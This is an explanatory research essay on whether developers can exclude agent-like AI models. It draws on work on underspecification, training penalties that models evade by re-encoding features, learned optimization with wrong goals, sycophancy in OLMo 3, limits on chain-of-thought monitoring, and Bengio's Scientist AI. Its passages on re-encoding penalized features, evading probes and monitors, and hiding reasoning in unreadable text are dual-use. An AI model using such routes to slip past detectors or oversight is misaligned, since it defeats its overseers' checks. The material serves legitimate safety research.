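Agent-like models can be excluded without making performance worse only if the models that pass the tests differ internally, and there is good evidence that they do. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it could return many models that do about equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. Such models can behave very differently on other data.

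One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic. It has two unknowns, the rate β at which infected people pass on the disease and the number of days D they stay infectious. Early on, the number of cases grows at a rate of β − 1/D, so early data determine only that difference. The growth rate is 0.3 per day both with β = 0.5 and D = 5 and with β = 0.4 and D = 10, so the two versions fit the early data equally well. But at the peak of the epidemic, about 23% of the population is infected at once in the first version and about 40% in the second.

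They found the same problem in neural networks. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random numbers used in training. On ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% correct, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's score on ordinary photographs only weakly predicted its score on the pixelated ones. Copies of a larger classifier, first trained on 300 million images, varied about as much on low-contrast photographs.

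Differences like this also appeared in systems for practical use. Two networks that look for eye disease in photographs of the retina gave almost equally reliable probabilities for images from the four types of camera in their training data, but not for images from a fifth type. A set of 100 language models trained to judge whether sentences have similar meanings all scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the main test, but some relied much more than others on stereotypes about which jobs women do.

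D'Amour and colleagues measured behaviour, but networks that respond differently to the same picture must be computing different things. Networks that always behave identically can also differ inside, because they can represent the same information in many ways. Developers may therefore be able to choose a model for its internals without lowering test performance. D'Amour and colleagues make a similar point about choosing models that handle new data better.

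The same variety also makes substitutes for agents more plausible, because if many different models can pass, some of the non-agents among them may generalize broadly. D'Amour and colleagues did not look for agents, and most of the failures they found were inept, so their results don't show how common broadly generalizing non-agents are.

A similar experiment could estimate a, b and c. Developers would train many copies of a model, test each one far outside its training data, and run an agency detector on all of them. Fifty copies would be too few, because even if all 50 were broad agents, a could still be as low as 0.94. If b is 0.999 and c is 0.1, exclusion brings the broad share below half only if a is above 0.999. To be confident of that, developers would need more than 3,000 broad models, all of them agents, and a detector that made almost no mistakes.

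### When the original argument works

Excluding agents makes a narrow model the more likely result if the remaining narrow models outweigh the remaining broad ones, that is, if

b(1 − a) < (1 − b)(1 − c).

For this to happen in practice, several conditions have to hold together:

- Narrow models that aren't agents must still be able to pass the tests. Developers therefore can't make the tests much wider than the job requires.
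- Nearly all the broad models that pass must be agents. With c at 0.1, a must be above 0.9 if b is 0.9, and above 0.999 if b is 0.999.
- The detector must recognize agents in every form that training is likely to produce. Under a simplicity prior, this means that a disguised agent, or any other broad model that the detector misses, must be more complicated than the simplest narrow model that passes.
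- If developers train against the detector instead of using it only to reject finished models, the structure must be a cause of breadth, and training must not be able to restore the structure in another form or achieve the same breadth without it.

A system with one well-defined job, such as reading addresses on envelopes, has the best chance of meeting these conditions, because many narrow models can do that job. The conditions are hardest to meet for general-purpose models, because their developers deliberately use tests that narrow models fail.

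## What happens to a feature that training penalizes

Developers who train against an agency detector, instead of keeping it in reserve to reject finished models, add its score to the quantity that training minimizes:

total loss = task loss + λ × penalty.

The task loss measures the model's errors on its training examples. The penalty is a number calculated from the model's weights or activations, and λ sets how much it counts. With λ = 0.1, a change that lowers the penalty by 1 lowers the total loss as long as it raises the task loss by less than 0.1. Adding a penalty like this is called regularization.

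Training can lower the penalty by removing the behavior the developers dislike or by changing it into a form the penalty doesn't measure. The second change often results in a lower total loss because it doesn't affect the task loss.

### The same function with different weights

Two weights are enough to show this. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, passes on its input if the input is positive and otherwise gives zero. Take a network with a single such unit:

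y = w₂ · max(0, w₁x).

The output is 6x for every positive x both when w₁ = 12 and w₂ = 0.5 and when w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3. Weight decay penalizes the sum of the squared weights, which is 144.25 for the first pair and 13 for the second, so the penalty can fall by 91% without changing the network's behavior. The lowest penalty that still gives this output is 12, when both weights equal √6.

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) proved that this kind of rescaling can make a standard measure of a ReLU network's sharpness arbitrarily large without changing its outputs. They used this result to challenge a popular explanation of generalization, which holds that networks generalize well when training ends in a flat rather than sharp region, where small changes to the weights barely increase the error. A measure that ignores scale doesn't fully solve the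 problem, because, as *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) points out, rescaling is only one way that different weights can represent the same function.

A penalty on activations has the same weakness. Suppose developers suspect that a component carries out a search, so they penalize the size of its activations. Training can divide the component's incoming weights by ten and multiply its outgoing weights by ten. If the component is built from ReLUs, it then performs the same search with activations a tenth of the size.

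Two versions of a model that behave identically can still respond differently to further training, as *Path-SGD* (2015) explains. Suppose the output for x = 1 is too high, and gradient descent takes one step of size 0.01 with an error signal of 1. The slope drops from 6 to about 4.56 in the version with weights 12 and 0.5, but only to about 5.87 in the version with weights 2 and 3. So even a penalty that doesn't change a model's current behaviour can affect what the model learns next.

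### Early attempts to remove a concept

Fairness researchers ran into these problems when they tried to remove gender or race from the activations of text models. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained a network to judge the sentiment of tweets while a second network, the adversary, tried to predict the author's race from the first network's activations. They also trained the first network to make the adversary fail. The adversary's final accuracy was 49.0%, no better than chance. But a new classifier of the same design, trained afterwards on the same activations, reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training. Without an adversary the figure had been 64.5%, so the method removed some of the information about race, but much less than one would infer from the adversary's accuracy.

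*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) examined word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. An influential method measured a word's gender bias by its position along the line between "she" and "he", then set that position to zero for words that are not gendered by definition. After this adjustment, Gonen and Goldberg used an algorithm to sort the 1,000 words that had been most biased into two groups by similarity. The groups matched the original bias for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the adjustment. "Nurse" was no longer closer to explicitly feminine words, but it was still near "receptionist" and "caregiver".

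A probe may detect more than the feature it was trained to find. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, consider a network that predicts people's professions and stores profession and gender separately. If the two are correlated in the data, a probe for gender may also use profession, even when gender alone would give it a perfect score. Standard training of the probe favours the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two groups, and a correlated feature can widen that gap. Removing what the probe detects then removes some information about profession too.

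To test this, Kumar and colleagues started with classifiers that did not use the unwanted concept, so removing it should have changed nothing. They repeatedly trained a linear probe for the concept and deleted the direction it found. On synthetic text, the classifier's accuracy eventually fell to chance. In another test, adversarial training made a classifier start using a concept it had not used before. A drop in performance after a removal is therefore poor evidence that the model relied on the concept.

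### Penalizing reliance

These methods tried to remove information, whereas Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) mostly tried to stop models from using it. For example, a program that screens résumés may represent an applicant's gender, as long as gender does not affect its decision. Their study from the interpretability company Goodfire, *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, is the most detailed account so far of what happens to an internal feature when training penalizes it.

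Let z be the activations at some layer, v the direction in which they move when the unwanted feature changes, and s the output of interest, such as the score for "waterbird". The simplest of their penalties is the square of

∇s · v,

which is the rate at which s changes as the activations move along v. Another, called Gradient × Input, is the square of (∇s · v)(z · v), so it also depends on how much of the feature is present in the activations.

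Their first experiment used pictures of landbirds and waterbirds on land and water backgrounds. In the 2,066 training images, every waterbird appeared on water and every landbird on land, so the background predicted the label as well as the bird did. The test images showed both types of bird on both backgrounds. Fel and colleagues reported worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the one of the four bird and background combinations that the model handles worst. To find v, they ran 64 birds through the network, each on both backgrounds, and averaged the differences in the activations. This required no labels for the type of bird.

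The vision network DINOv2 reached a worst-group accuracy of 51.6% with ordinary training. A reliance penalty on its last layer raised this to between 93% and 97.7%, depending on the form of the penalty. All the network's weights could change here, and the experimenters estimated v again every 100 steps. When they froze the network below the penalized layer, all seven forms of the penalty raised worst-group accuracy above 94%. The background stayed exactly as readable as before, because training could change only how the last part of the network used it.

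The choice of v mattered more than the form of the penalty. In a separate comparison with a frozen network, penalizing the averaged difference gave about 90%, while penalizing the direction found by a probe gave about 80%, although both came from the same balanced set of images. An example with two units shows why a good detector can be a poor target. In this example, moving a bird from land to water raises the first unit by 1 and leaves the second alone, while a brighter photograph raises both equally. The best detector of the background subtracts the second unit from the first, which cancels the brightness. If a penalty makes the output insensitive to that difference, the output can still be the sum of the two units, which rises by 1 whenever the background changes from land to water. A penalty along the direction in which the activations move would force the output to ignore the first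 unit, and therefore the background.

### Where the background went

When the experimenters kept v fixed at its initial value, worst-group accuracy still improved. The output became insensitive to the original direction, but the layers below re-encoded the background along a different direction, which the penalty did not cover.

Re-estimating v often enough lets the penalty follow the background. With a new estimate every 50 steps, worst-group accuracy rose from about 85% to about 95% after the first update and stayed there. With a new estimate every 5,000 steps, the output's dependence on the background dropped after each update and then grew back.

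Some penalties removed the background from the activations altogether. Gradient × Input multiplies the output's sensitivity to the background by the amount of background in the activations, so training can reduce the penalty by shrinking either factor. When this penalty was applied to the last layer, the average activations for land and water merged, and even a new nonlinear probe could no longer tell them apart. The averages stayed separate under the plain gradient penalty. Developers can prevent this loss by treating the amount of background as a constant when they calculate the penalty's gradient, so that the penalty no longer pushes the lower layers to drop the background.

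Fel and colleagues compared their penalties with LEACE, an existing method that removes from a chosen layer's activations any information a linear probe could use. They applied it at the network's ninth layer while the whole network continued training. They measured how often a probe gave a higher score to a water image than to a land image, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The result was 0.44 for the original probe and 0.59 for a new linear probe, but it stayed above 0.98 for nonlinear probes.

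LEACE makes the average activations the same for both backgrounds, and linear probes depend on differences in the average. The activations can still vary around that average differently for each background. In the earlier example of the door and the night, each unit in the second network is on half the time whether the door is open or shut, but the two units together reveal the door's state. After LEACE was applied, DINOv2 made the background readable by linear probes again within two layers. Reliance penalties at the ninth layer left the background readable there throughout and gave a worst-group accuracy between 85.9% and 93.8%, better than with LEACE.

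### Why blocked information grows back

Fel and colleagues explain re-encoding with a two-layer linear model. The first layer turns the inputs x into activations z = Wx. One of the inputs, u, is something the developers want the network to ignore. The developers find the directions in z that represent u and add a fixed filter P, which sets the components of z along those directions to zero. The second layer calculates the output ŷ = w · Pz. The filter corresponds to an extremely strong penalty on the original representation of u.

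Let δ = ŷ − y be the error on an example, and let W_u be the column of W that carries u into the activations. Gradient descent then changes this column at the rate

dW_u/dt = −(Pw) · E(δu),

where E is an average over the training examples. Pw is the part of the output weights that the filter leaves intact. It can't be zero in a useful network, because the network also reads its legitimate inputs through it. E(δu) measures how closely the errors follow u. In a well-trained network it is zero, since any such pattern would already have led training to adjust the weights. But the filter takes away u's contribution to the output, and the errors begin to follow u. If u is independent of the other inputs, then just after the filter goes in

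E(δu) = −β,

where β is the weight that the best possible linear predictor gives to u. The representation of u therefore regrows at a rate proportional to how useful u is for the task. It regrows along Pw, which lies outside the directions that the filter blocks. The old representation stays where it was, because the filter stops gradients as well as signals.

Regrowth begins with the first step and doesn't depend on any remnant of the old representation. Suppose β is 2, Pw has length 1, and the output weights stay fixed. With a step size of 0.01, each step restores 1% of what is still missing, starting with 0.02 of the missing 2. Half of the old reliance is back after 69 steps and 99% after about 460. If u were useless for the task, β would be zero and nothing would grow back.

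Other inputs can partly replace u if they are correlated with it. The network then quickly recovers some performance by relying more on those inputs, and returns to u only slowly. With a correlation of 0.95, stopping training at the best moment leaves reliance on u at about 53% of its old level, while only about 2% of the extra error that the filter caused remains. Training to the end restores the reliance completely. A penalty that seems to work in a short run could therefore fail in a longer one.

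Moving the filter every time u reappears also removes part of the legitimate inputs, because the new representation of u shares a direction with them. In a small nonlinear network, Fel and colleagues moved the filter at least once every ten steps. Linear probes then found almost no trace of u, but the network kept using u in a nonlinear form. Its accuracy just after a new filter was applied was 80%, while the best possible accuracy without u was about 65%.

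The bird classifier was a much easier case. The bird predicted the label as reliably as the background did, so once the network had learned to use the bird, going back to the background would not have reduced its remaining errors.

### Penalties in language models

Fel and colleagues used the same approach against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. They asked models multiple-choice questions, told them their answers were wrong, and counted how often the models changed their answers. OLMo 3, an open language model with 7 billion weights, had become more sycophantic during preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies. The cause was hard to find in the data. Another language model judged less than 1% of the examples to be sycophantic, and removing 30,000 suspicious pairs reduced sycophancy only slightly.

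They repeated the preference training but penalized the model whenever its preference between two replies depended on a "giving in" direction. In the run whose internals they studied most closely, this direction came from 4,706 conversations in which the model, before preference training, had either abandoned a correct answer or stood by it. With the Gradient × Input penalty, sycophancy stayed close to its earlier level, and the model kept almost all the benchmark gains from preference training. This penalty also worked for models with 13 and 32 billion weights. Some other forms of the penalty had worked on the bird pictures but failed here.

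The model still represented the difference between giving in and standing firm. The original direction detected it slightly less well, with its score falling from 0.981 to 0.931, but a new linear probe detected it perfectly. A little of the information had moved, and the behaviour improved even though all the information could still be read.

Wehner and Fritz (2025) had less success with a more direct penalty in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*. They trained Gemma-3-1B, a small language model, on toxic internet comments and added λ times a probe's estimate of toxicity to the loss. The share of toxic replies rose from 22% to 38% without the penalty and to 35% with it. They tested each model on 100 prompts and trained it only once, so the benefit is three replies and could easily be chance. Increasing λ from 1 to 1,000 didn't steadily reduce toxicity either.

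New probes could still detect toxicity in the penalized model almost perfectly. Wehner and Fritz believe that training mostly lowered the original probe's scores for toxic and harmless replies alike and left their order unchanged. If so, the penalty fell because the numbers changed more than the behaviour did, much as in the network with two weights.

In their second method, the model wrote five replies to each prompt, the probe used the model's activations to pick the least and most toxic, and preference training then favoured the first over the second. Toxic replies fell from 23% to 14% with one probe and to 15% with ten, and new probes still detected toxicity well. A classifier that read only the text did better, with 11%. The probe affected training only through the choice of replies, so shifting the activations behind a given reply could not lower the loss. Other studies, most of them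 about models that evade monitors, have also found that the outcome depends heavily on how a probe's score is used in training.

### Telling the outcomes apart

A penalty on a feature can fall because the model relies on the feature less, erases it, or re-encodes it. To tell these apart, researchers need to know whether the output still changes with the feature and whether a newly trained probe can detect the feature at the penalized layer.

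| Outcome | Does the output depend on the feature? | New linear probe | New nonlinear probe | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced reliance | Little or not at all | Can read it | Can read it | Plain gradient penalty on bird backgrounds |
| Erasure | Not through this layer | Fails | Fails | Gradient × Input on the last layer |
| Linear re-encoding | Possibly | Can read it, along a new direction | Can read it | Penalty on one fixed direction |
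| Nonlinear re-encoding | Possibly | Fails | Can read it | LEACE at the ninth layer |

More than one of these can happen at once. With a fixed direction, the bird classifier re-encoded the background but relied on it less. This is possible because a re-encoded feature affects behaviour only if later layers use the new form. In the sycophancy experiment, the model relied less on the penalized feature and also re-encoded a small amount of it linearly.

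As with plans in language models, a probe alone can't show whether a model relies on a feature. Fel and colleagues tested reliance by showing the model each bird on both backgrounds. A lower penalty is even weaker evidence than a failed probe, because all four outcomes in the table lower the penalty.

### What carries over to agency

None of these experiments penalized planning or any other agent-like structure, but the equation for regrowth doesn't depend on what u stands for, so there is reason to expect similar regrowth in those cases. If planning helps with the training tasks and a penalty blocks one representation of it, training will tend to build another to reduce the remaining errors. Nayebi's result that competent memories need to match only up to recoding also suggests that the new representation could work just as well for those tasks.

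A penalty on agency would be harder to set up because agency has no known direction. Fel and colleagues could paste the same bird onto two backgrounds, but nobody has pairs of inputs that differ only in whether a general-purpose model plans. The Sokoban network is the closest case to a known direction, since researchers know which of its channels hold the routes. But its plan takes up 59 channels and develops over many steps, so no single direction would capture it.

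Developers might instead train a probe to distinguish hard problems, which seem to need planning, from easy ones. The work of Kumar and colleagues suggests that such a probe would pick up difficulty and general competence along with planning. Removing what the probe detects could then make the model worse at almost everything. The developers might take its narrower competence as confirmation of Wijk's argument, even though they had only damaged the model.

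Another experiment by Fel and colleagues suggests a partial solution to the lack of labels. They trained a classifier to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, using 1,152 images in which every patient with a collapsed lung also had a chest drain, a tube used to treat it. The classifier's worst-group accuracy was 33.3%, compared with 56.0% for one trained on balanced data. They split the network's activations into thousands of features. For 120 of these, they showed a language model the X-rays on which each feature was most active and asked which features were not evidence of the disease. One version of the instructions never mentioned drains. Penalizing the classifier for relying on the features the language model chose raised worst-group accuracy to 56.0% or higher in several cases, and sets of eight directions worked better than a single one.

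The method still relied on some labels. The researchers estimated the directions using images from a pool they had already balanced for drains, and they chose their settings with labelled validation images. Each group had only 25 test patients, so one patient shifts a group's accuracy by four percentage points. A language model could search for planning features in a similar way, but a drain is plainly visible in an X-ray, whereas the model would have to recognize part of a computation from the texts or positions that activate it.

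Even if developers find the right features, penalizing them may not narrow the model. Fel and colleagues wanted the classifier to rely on something other than the background, and the bird was a good substitute. Developers who penalize search to narrow a model want search to have no substitute. If amortized planning can do the same work, training can shift the model from search to learned patterns, as it shifted the classifier from background to bird. The model would then pass the tests for reduced reliance on search, or even for its erasure, and still be just as broadly competent. If no substitute exists, the model would do worse on any task that needs search, and it would be under pressure to rebuild search for as long as training lasted.

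Developers could reduce this drawback by penalizing search only in some situations. Fel and colleagues trained an image classifier to follow conditional rules, such as recognizing a golf ball by its tee when a tee is visible and by the ball itself otherwise. When a tee was present, covering it lowered the classifier's score by about 27%, while covering the ball lowered it by about 7%. A similar rule might allow search within a model's own job and penalize it elsewhere. Training would then need examples from outside the job and an internal feature that reliably identifies them. The golf-ball classifier only had to detect a tee, and nobody has tested whether such a rule holds in situations unlike those used to train it.

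## Restricting the architecture instead of penalizing the model

Developers can also leave the loss unchanged and choose a kind of network in which agents are hard to express. Wijk's third step allows for this as well as for a penalty. If developers penalize one representation, training can still produce another. A limit on the architecture has the advantage of holding for every setting of the weights, so a network without loops can't run a loop however it is trained. But training can still produce other ways to do the same job within the limit, so the effect depends on what those ways are and how many resources they need.

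### When training might produce an optimizer

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) describes conditions that might make agent-like models more or less likely. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it represents internally. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did all the searching. *Learned optimization* occurs when training, itself a search, produces a model that is also an optimizer. Such a model is close to having agent-like structure, although the definition doesn't include a world model.

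One condition is how varied the task is. Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining options. Suppose that an environment contains N situations, each of which needs its own policy, and that training can supply P bits in total. It can spend f(x) of them on building a search that supplies x bits whenever the model runs, and spread the rest over the N situations. Each situation then gets

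(P − f(x)) / N + x bits.

The model can direct its whole search at its current situation, so x isn't divided by N. The table below uses invented numbers, with P = 10,000 and f(x) = x². The last column shows the total if the architecture limits the search to 5 bits.

| Situations (N) | Best x | Total without search | Total with the best x | Total with x limited to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1,000 | 1,002.5 | 1,002.5 |
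| 100 | 50 | 100 | 125 | 104.75 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 100 | 15 |

The limit removes none of the optimization with 10 situations but 85% of it with 1,000. This favours restricting the architecture, because a limit on search would most weaken models that have to handle many kinds of situation. But the calculation assumes that the situations have nothing in common. If a pattern learned in one also works in others, training has fewer separate policies to tune, and a model without search can also be broad. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that their model rests on many questionable assumptions.

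A model may learn to generalize broadly even without varied tasks. If the task is to get through one long maze, a list of every turn is long, while a program that can solve any maze is fairly short. Training that strongly favours short descriptions might therefore produce a general maze solver from a single maze, even though the developers wanted to avoid that breadth.

Tasks that involve predicting people may also favour optimizers, since training on them could teach a model to plan. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that developers could lower the risk of producing an optimizer by building many specialized systems, each trained on a restricted task. Gradient descent might fail to reach an optimizer even where one would do well, because a partly formed optimizer may perform no better than none. Optimizers are easier to reach in larger networks and networks with memory.

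They expect a preference for short descriptions to favour optimizers and a penalty on running time to discourage them, since working out good rules during training saves computation when the model runs. But they call the time penalty a "double-edged sword" because any optimizers that still appear could be more likely to have the wrong goal, as the penalty favours goals that are quick to evaluate over the one the developers intended. Evolution similarly produced people who want food and company, which they can recognize at once, instead of people who calculate how each act will affect the spread of their genes.

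### The smallest circuit for a task

A Boolean circuit is a fixed arrangement of gates, each of which combines yes-or-no signals into a new one. It has no loops, so a search that a program can express as a short loop needs separate gates for every step. Hubinger and colleagues speculate that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit for a problem can be a learned optimizer. If they are right, developers could make agents less likely by favouring small circuits over short programs.

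One argument for the conjecture considers an optimizer that does its task only because it has worked out that doing so serves some other goal. On this argument, the gates that do this reasoning contribute nothing to the answers, so removing them should leave a smaller circuit that does the task equally well. However, the same gates may also help with the task, as in Flint's tangled programs, and then we can't simply remove them.

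Encoding a wrong goal doesn't always take extra gates, either. Hubinger and colleagues describe mazes in which every door is red during training, so heading for doors earns the same reward as heading for red things. Recognizing red probably takes fewer gates than recognizing a door. So if the smallest circuit does contain an optimizer, that optimizer may well have the wrong goal.

Imitation is another difficulty for the conjecture. If the task is to reproduce a particular agent's choices, the smallest circuit has to carry out that agent's search and inherits the agent's goal, unless a smaller circuit can arrive at the same choices another way. Language models learn largely by imitating text that people wrote in pursuit of their own goals, so this exception could matter in practice.

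The shallowest circuit may instead be a lookup table. If gates can take any number of inputs, two layers are enough for any function, because the first layer can recognize each input whose correct answer is "yes" and the second can check whether any of them occurred. A chain of 29 small gates can decide whether an odd number of 30 switches are on by updating a running answer, while the two-layer circuit needs about 537 million gates in its first layer. A limit on depth rules out a compact search only if a limit on size also rules out the table.

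Developers can't find the smallest circuit for a realistic task. Even with seven inputs and 20 two-input gates, there are more than 10^71 ways to choose and connect the gates. Real training favors small circuits only loosely, if at all, so proving the conjecture would provide little assurance about real models.

### Trading search for training

A developer could instead forbid the model from searching while it runs, or limit how long it searches. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much extra training makes up for a smaller search in Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3-by-3 to 9-by-9 with AlphaZero, a method in which a tree search improves on the network's choice of moves and the network learns from the improved choices.

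On the largest board, each tenfold increase in training computation allowed about a 15-fold reduction in computation during play, with no loss of strength. This held down to a search of a single position, where the player uses the network's output without looking ahead. At that rate, replacing a search of 512 positions would take roughly 200 times as much training computation. Jones had expected search during play to need much less computation than training, and suggests that the exchange is possible because search has to find a good move for only one position, while training has to improve play across all of them.

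A ban on search at run time would therefore make strong play require more training without preventing it. The training itself still used search, so this is another case of amortized planning. The training needed for perfect play also rose about sevenfold with each step up in board size. If that trend continued, an 11-by-11 board would need about 49 times as much training as a 9-by-9 one.

Jones tested the networks only on the game they had trained on. When the starting position changed, the chess transformer that Mészáros and colleagues tested lost more of its strength than the engines that search did. Extra training may therefore replace search on familiar problems but not on unfamiliar ones. If so, limiting search would narrow the model. Nobody has measured how much extra training it takes to replace a given amount of search on tasks outside the training data, which is the measurement that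 matters most for Wijk's argument.

### Fixed depth and written reasoning

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a transformer with a fixed number of layers, storing numbers with a fixed number of bits and writing no intermediate steps, can solve only problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth doesn't grow with the length of the input. Such circuits can't solve the 30-switch problem, extended to any number of switches, unless they become enormous.

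Writing out a chain of thought removes this restriction. A transformer that writes T steps can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can solve, because it can in effect write down the result of one gate at a time and read it back. In experiments, written steps greatly improved accuracy on tasks such as repeated squaring, where each calculation uses the previous result. The improvement was largest for transformers with few layers.

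Fan and Xiao (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, studied the effect of removing a model's chain of written steps. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that shallow computation can achieve on it. They proved that replacing the chain with filler, or with a restatement of the question, lowers a transformer's accuracy to this ceiling no matter how it was trained. Small transformers trained to write chains solved problems of every length they tested, but fell to chance when the experimenters erased the chain. Reasoning models with published weights also fell to the baseline on the same kind of problem when they had to work without their chains.

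Banning written steps removes an ability that training can't restore within the same architecture. But the ban doesn't limit abilities that need few steps in a row. The best chess transformers play well in a single pass, and a model could store an enormous number of facts and rules of thumb without reasoning at length.

The limit is also loose for networks with many layers. Suppose the task is to follow five cups through a long series of swaps. A network could combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. Ten rounds are enough for 1,024 swaps and twenty for about a million, so a network with a hundred layers might handle any realistic number without writing anything down. The theorems concern what happens as problems grow indefinitely and don't show where the limit starts to matter for a particular model.

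Developers could use the limit to monitor a model instead of to narrow its generalization. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) proposes measuring how much serial computation a model can do between written tokens. If that amount is small, any long plan has to pass through the text, where a monitor might find it. But the theorems show only that the necessary information is in the text, and a model could write it in a form people can't follow.

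### Memory and built-in search

Memory lets an optimizer store partial results and continue from them later. A model with no memory between uses can't carry an unfinished plan from one question to the next, but its surroundings may hold the plan for it. Ruoss and colleagues' chess transformer picks each move from the current position alone and still plays a coherent game, because the board records what it has done. A language model that starts afresh each time can continue a plan from a file or an earlier message. Even without such a record, copies with the same weights will respond to the same kind of situation in the same way, so they can keep steering toward one outcome without remembering it.

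Hubinger and colleagues also consider building a search procedure into the system, as in AlphaZero. If that search is good, learning another during training would help less. Developers would also know where the search is and could train its objective directly, though a learned objective can still be wrong in unfamiliar situations. This approach doesn't avoid agents, but it fits Wijk's reason for liking hypothesis H, which is that people can more easily predict a model whose goal and search they can identify.

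### Searching for an architecture

Developers could have a program search for an architecture that performs well but rarely produces agents, instead of choosing limits by hand. Automated searches for architectures already exist and are known as neural architecture search. The simplest approach trains many candidate designs and keeps the best, but there are usually far too many to train them all. A small network module with 14 connections and eight possible operations for each has about 4.4 trillion (8^14) versions.

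Differentiable architecture search, or DARTS, avoids training each version separately. It works roughly as follows, as *DARTS+* (2019) describes:

1. Build one large network in which every connection applies all the candidate operations at once. These include filters for detecting patterns in images and a *skip connection*, which passes its input on unchanged.
2. Give every operation on every connection a strength α, and add up the operations' outputs in proportions that depend on these strengths.
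3. Adjust the network's ordinary weights to reduce its error on training data, and adjust the strengths to reduce its error on separate validation data.
4. Keep the strongest operation on each connection, and the two strongest connections into each intermediate point.
5. Stack copies of the resulting module into a new network.

If the search runs for too long, the selected module fills up with skip connections and performs badly, which *DARTS+* calls collapse. According to the survey *Efficient Automation of Neural Network Design* (2023), skip connections make the large network learn faster and so reduce its validation error faster, and the search therefore gives them more weight and the other operations less. As a result, the search can improve its own objective while the design it will select gets worse.

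*Adaptive Channel Allocation for Robust Differentiable Architecture Search* (2022) reports five runs of DARTS in which the selected network's test error closely followed its share of skip connections. Leaving these connections out of the search and adding them back afterwards made the results better and more stable. In *DARTS-*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2020) found that skip connections could start at a disadvantage and still come to dominate. They add a separate skip connection during the search, which speeds up learning whatever the search selects, so the candidates compete more fairly.

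Other methods use warning signs of a collapse. RobustDARTS, which Arber Zela and colleagues introduced in 2020, tracks how sharply the validation error curves as the strengths change, because sharp curvature tends to come before a collapse. In *Noisy Differentiable Architecture Search*, Chu (2020) objects that most such methods describe what a collapse looks like and then avoid it, which is not the same as finding a good design.

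The validation error of the large mixed network is a low-compute proxy for how well the selected design will perform after training on its own. Other proxies rate a design from its untrained weights. In benchmark comparisons, several of these have ranked designs no better than a simple count of weights or operations. By 2025, some researchers had moved on to modifying large pretrained models or having language models propose new designs, but the usual objectives were still accuracy, speed and cost.

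An objective for avoiding agents would be much harder to measure. Whether a network is an agent depends on its trained weights, and the same architecture can produce both agents and non-agents. Developers would therefore have to train and test multiple copies of each design, so testing 50 copies of 1,000 designs would take 50,000 training runs. They could save money with a shared network like the one in DARTS, but they would be measuring agency in a mixture of designs, and a design that is harmless in the mixture might behave differently on its own.

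The agency detector would also have to work across different architectures. If it missed agents in certain designs, the search would favour those designs. An architecture search needs a reliable measure of agency at least as much as a penalty does.

### Scientist AI

The most detailed proposal for a capable non-agent mostly restricts the training process and the surrounding system. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, goal-directedness and *affordances*, meaning the actions open to a system. They think removing any one of these would prevent most kinds of loss of control. Their proposed Scientist AI would be highly intelligent but have no goals, and its only action would be to state probabilities.

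Scientist AI is meant to answer questions in any field. If it worked, it would be broadly competent without being an agent, which would make it a counterexample to Wijk's second step. Its safety would depend on having no goal, which is a different way of avoiding malign failures from the one Wijk described.

It has two main parts. A *world model* proposes theories about what causes what, and an *inference machine* uses them to answer questions. The world model gives a theory T, whose description takes L bits, a weight proportional to

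2^(−L) × P(D | T),

where P(D | T) is the probability of the observed data D if the theory is true. To estimate the probability of an answer Y to a question X, the inference machine averages over the theories:

P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(T | D) · P(Y | X, T).

Suppose two theories explain the data equally well, but one gives an action a 90% chance of causing harm and the other gives it 2%. If both have the same weight, the average is 46%, and a cautious user would not go ahead. Ordinary training might produce a model that matches only one of the theories and outputs either 90% or 2%. Nobody can compute the average over all possible theories, so a neural network would learn to approximate it, partly from examples that the world model generates.

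### Safeguards against hidden agency

Bengio and colleagues discuss several ways agency could still arise. For example, training could reward a predictor for changing the world to make its predictions come true. To prevent this, their training objective depends only on a fixed dataset and the prior, not on what happens after someone uses an answer.

An answer can also affect whether it turns out to be correct. If a trusted system predicts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and make it fail, while a prediction that the bank is sound may keep it open. Either prediction would be accurate, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which to give. Bengio and colleagues propose asking what would happen if nobody saw the answer. They also want to screen out questions with contradictory assumptions, because probabilities that depend on an assumption with probability zero are undefined.

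The system would keep no memory between questions. Bengio and colleagues also expect the prior to give less weight to theories with hidden agendas, since ten bits of "agentic instructions" would divide a theory's weight by 1,024.

Hubinger and colleagues expect a preference for short descriptions to favour optimizers, because replacing a long list of rules with a search can make a program shorter. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 2025 argument that adding an agenda to a theory that already explains the data makes the theory longer. The 2025 argument is also only about the theories. The inference machine is a neural network with its own learned weights, and it could learn to search even if the theory is short and honest.

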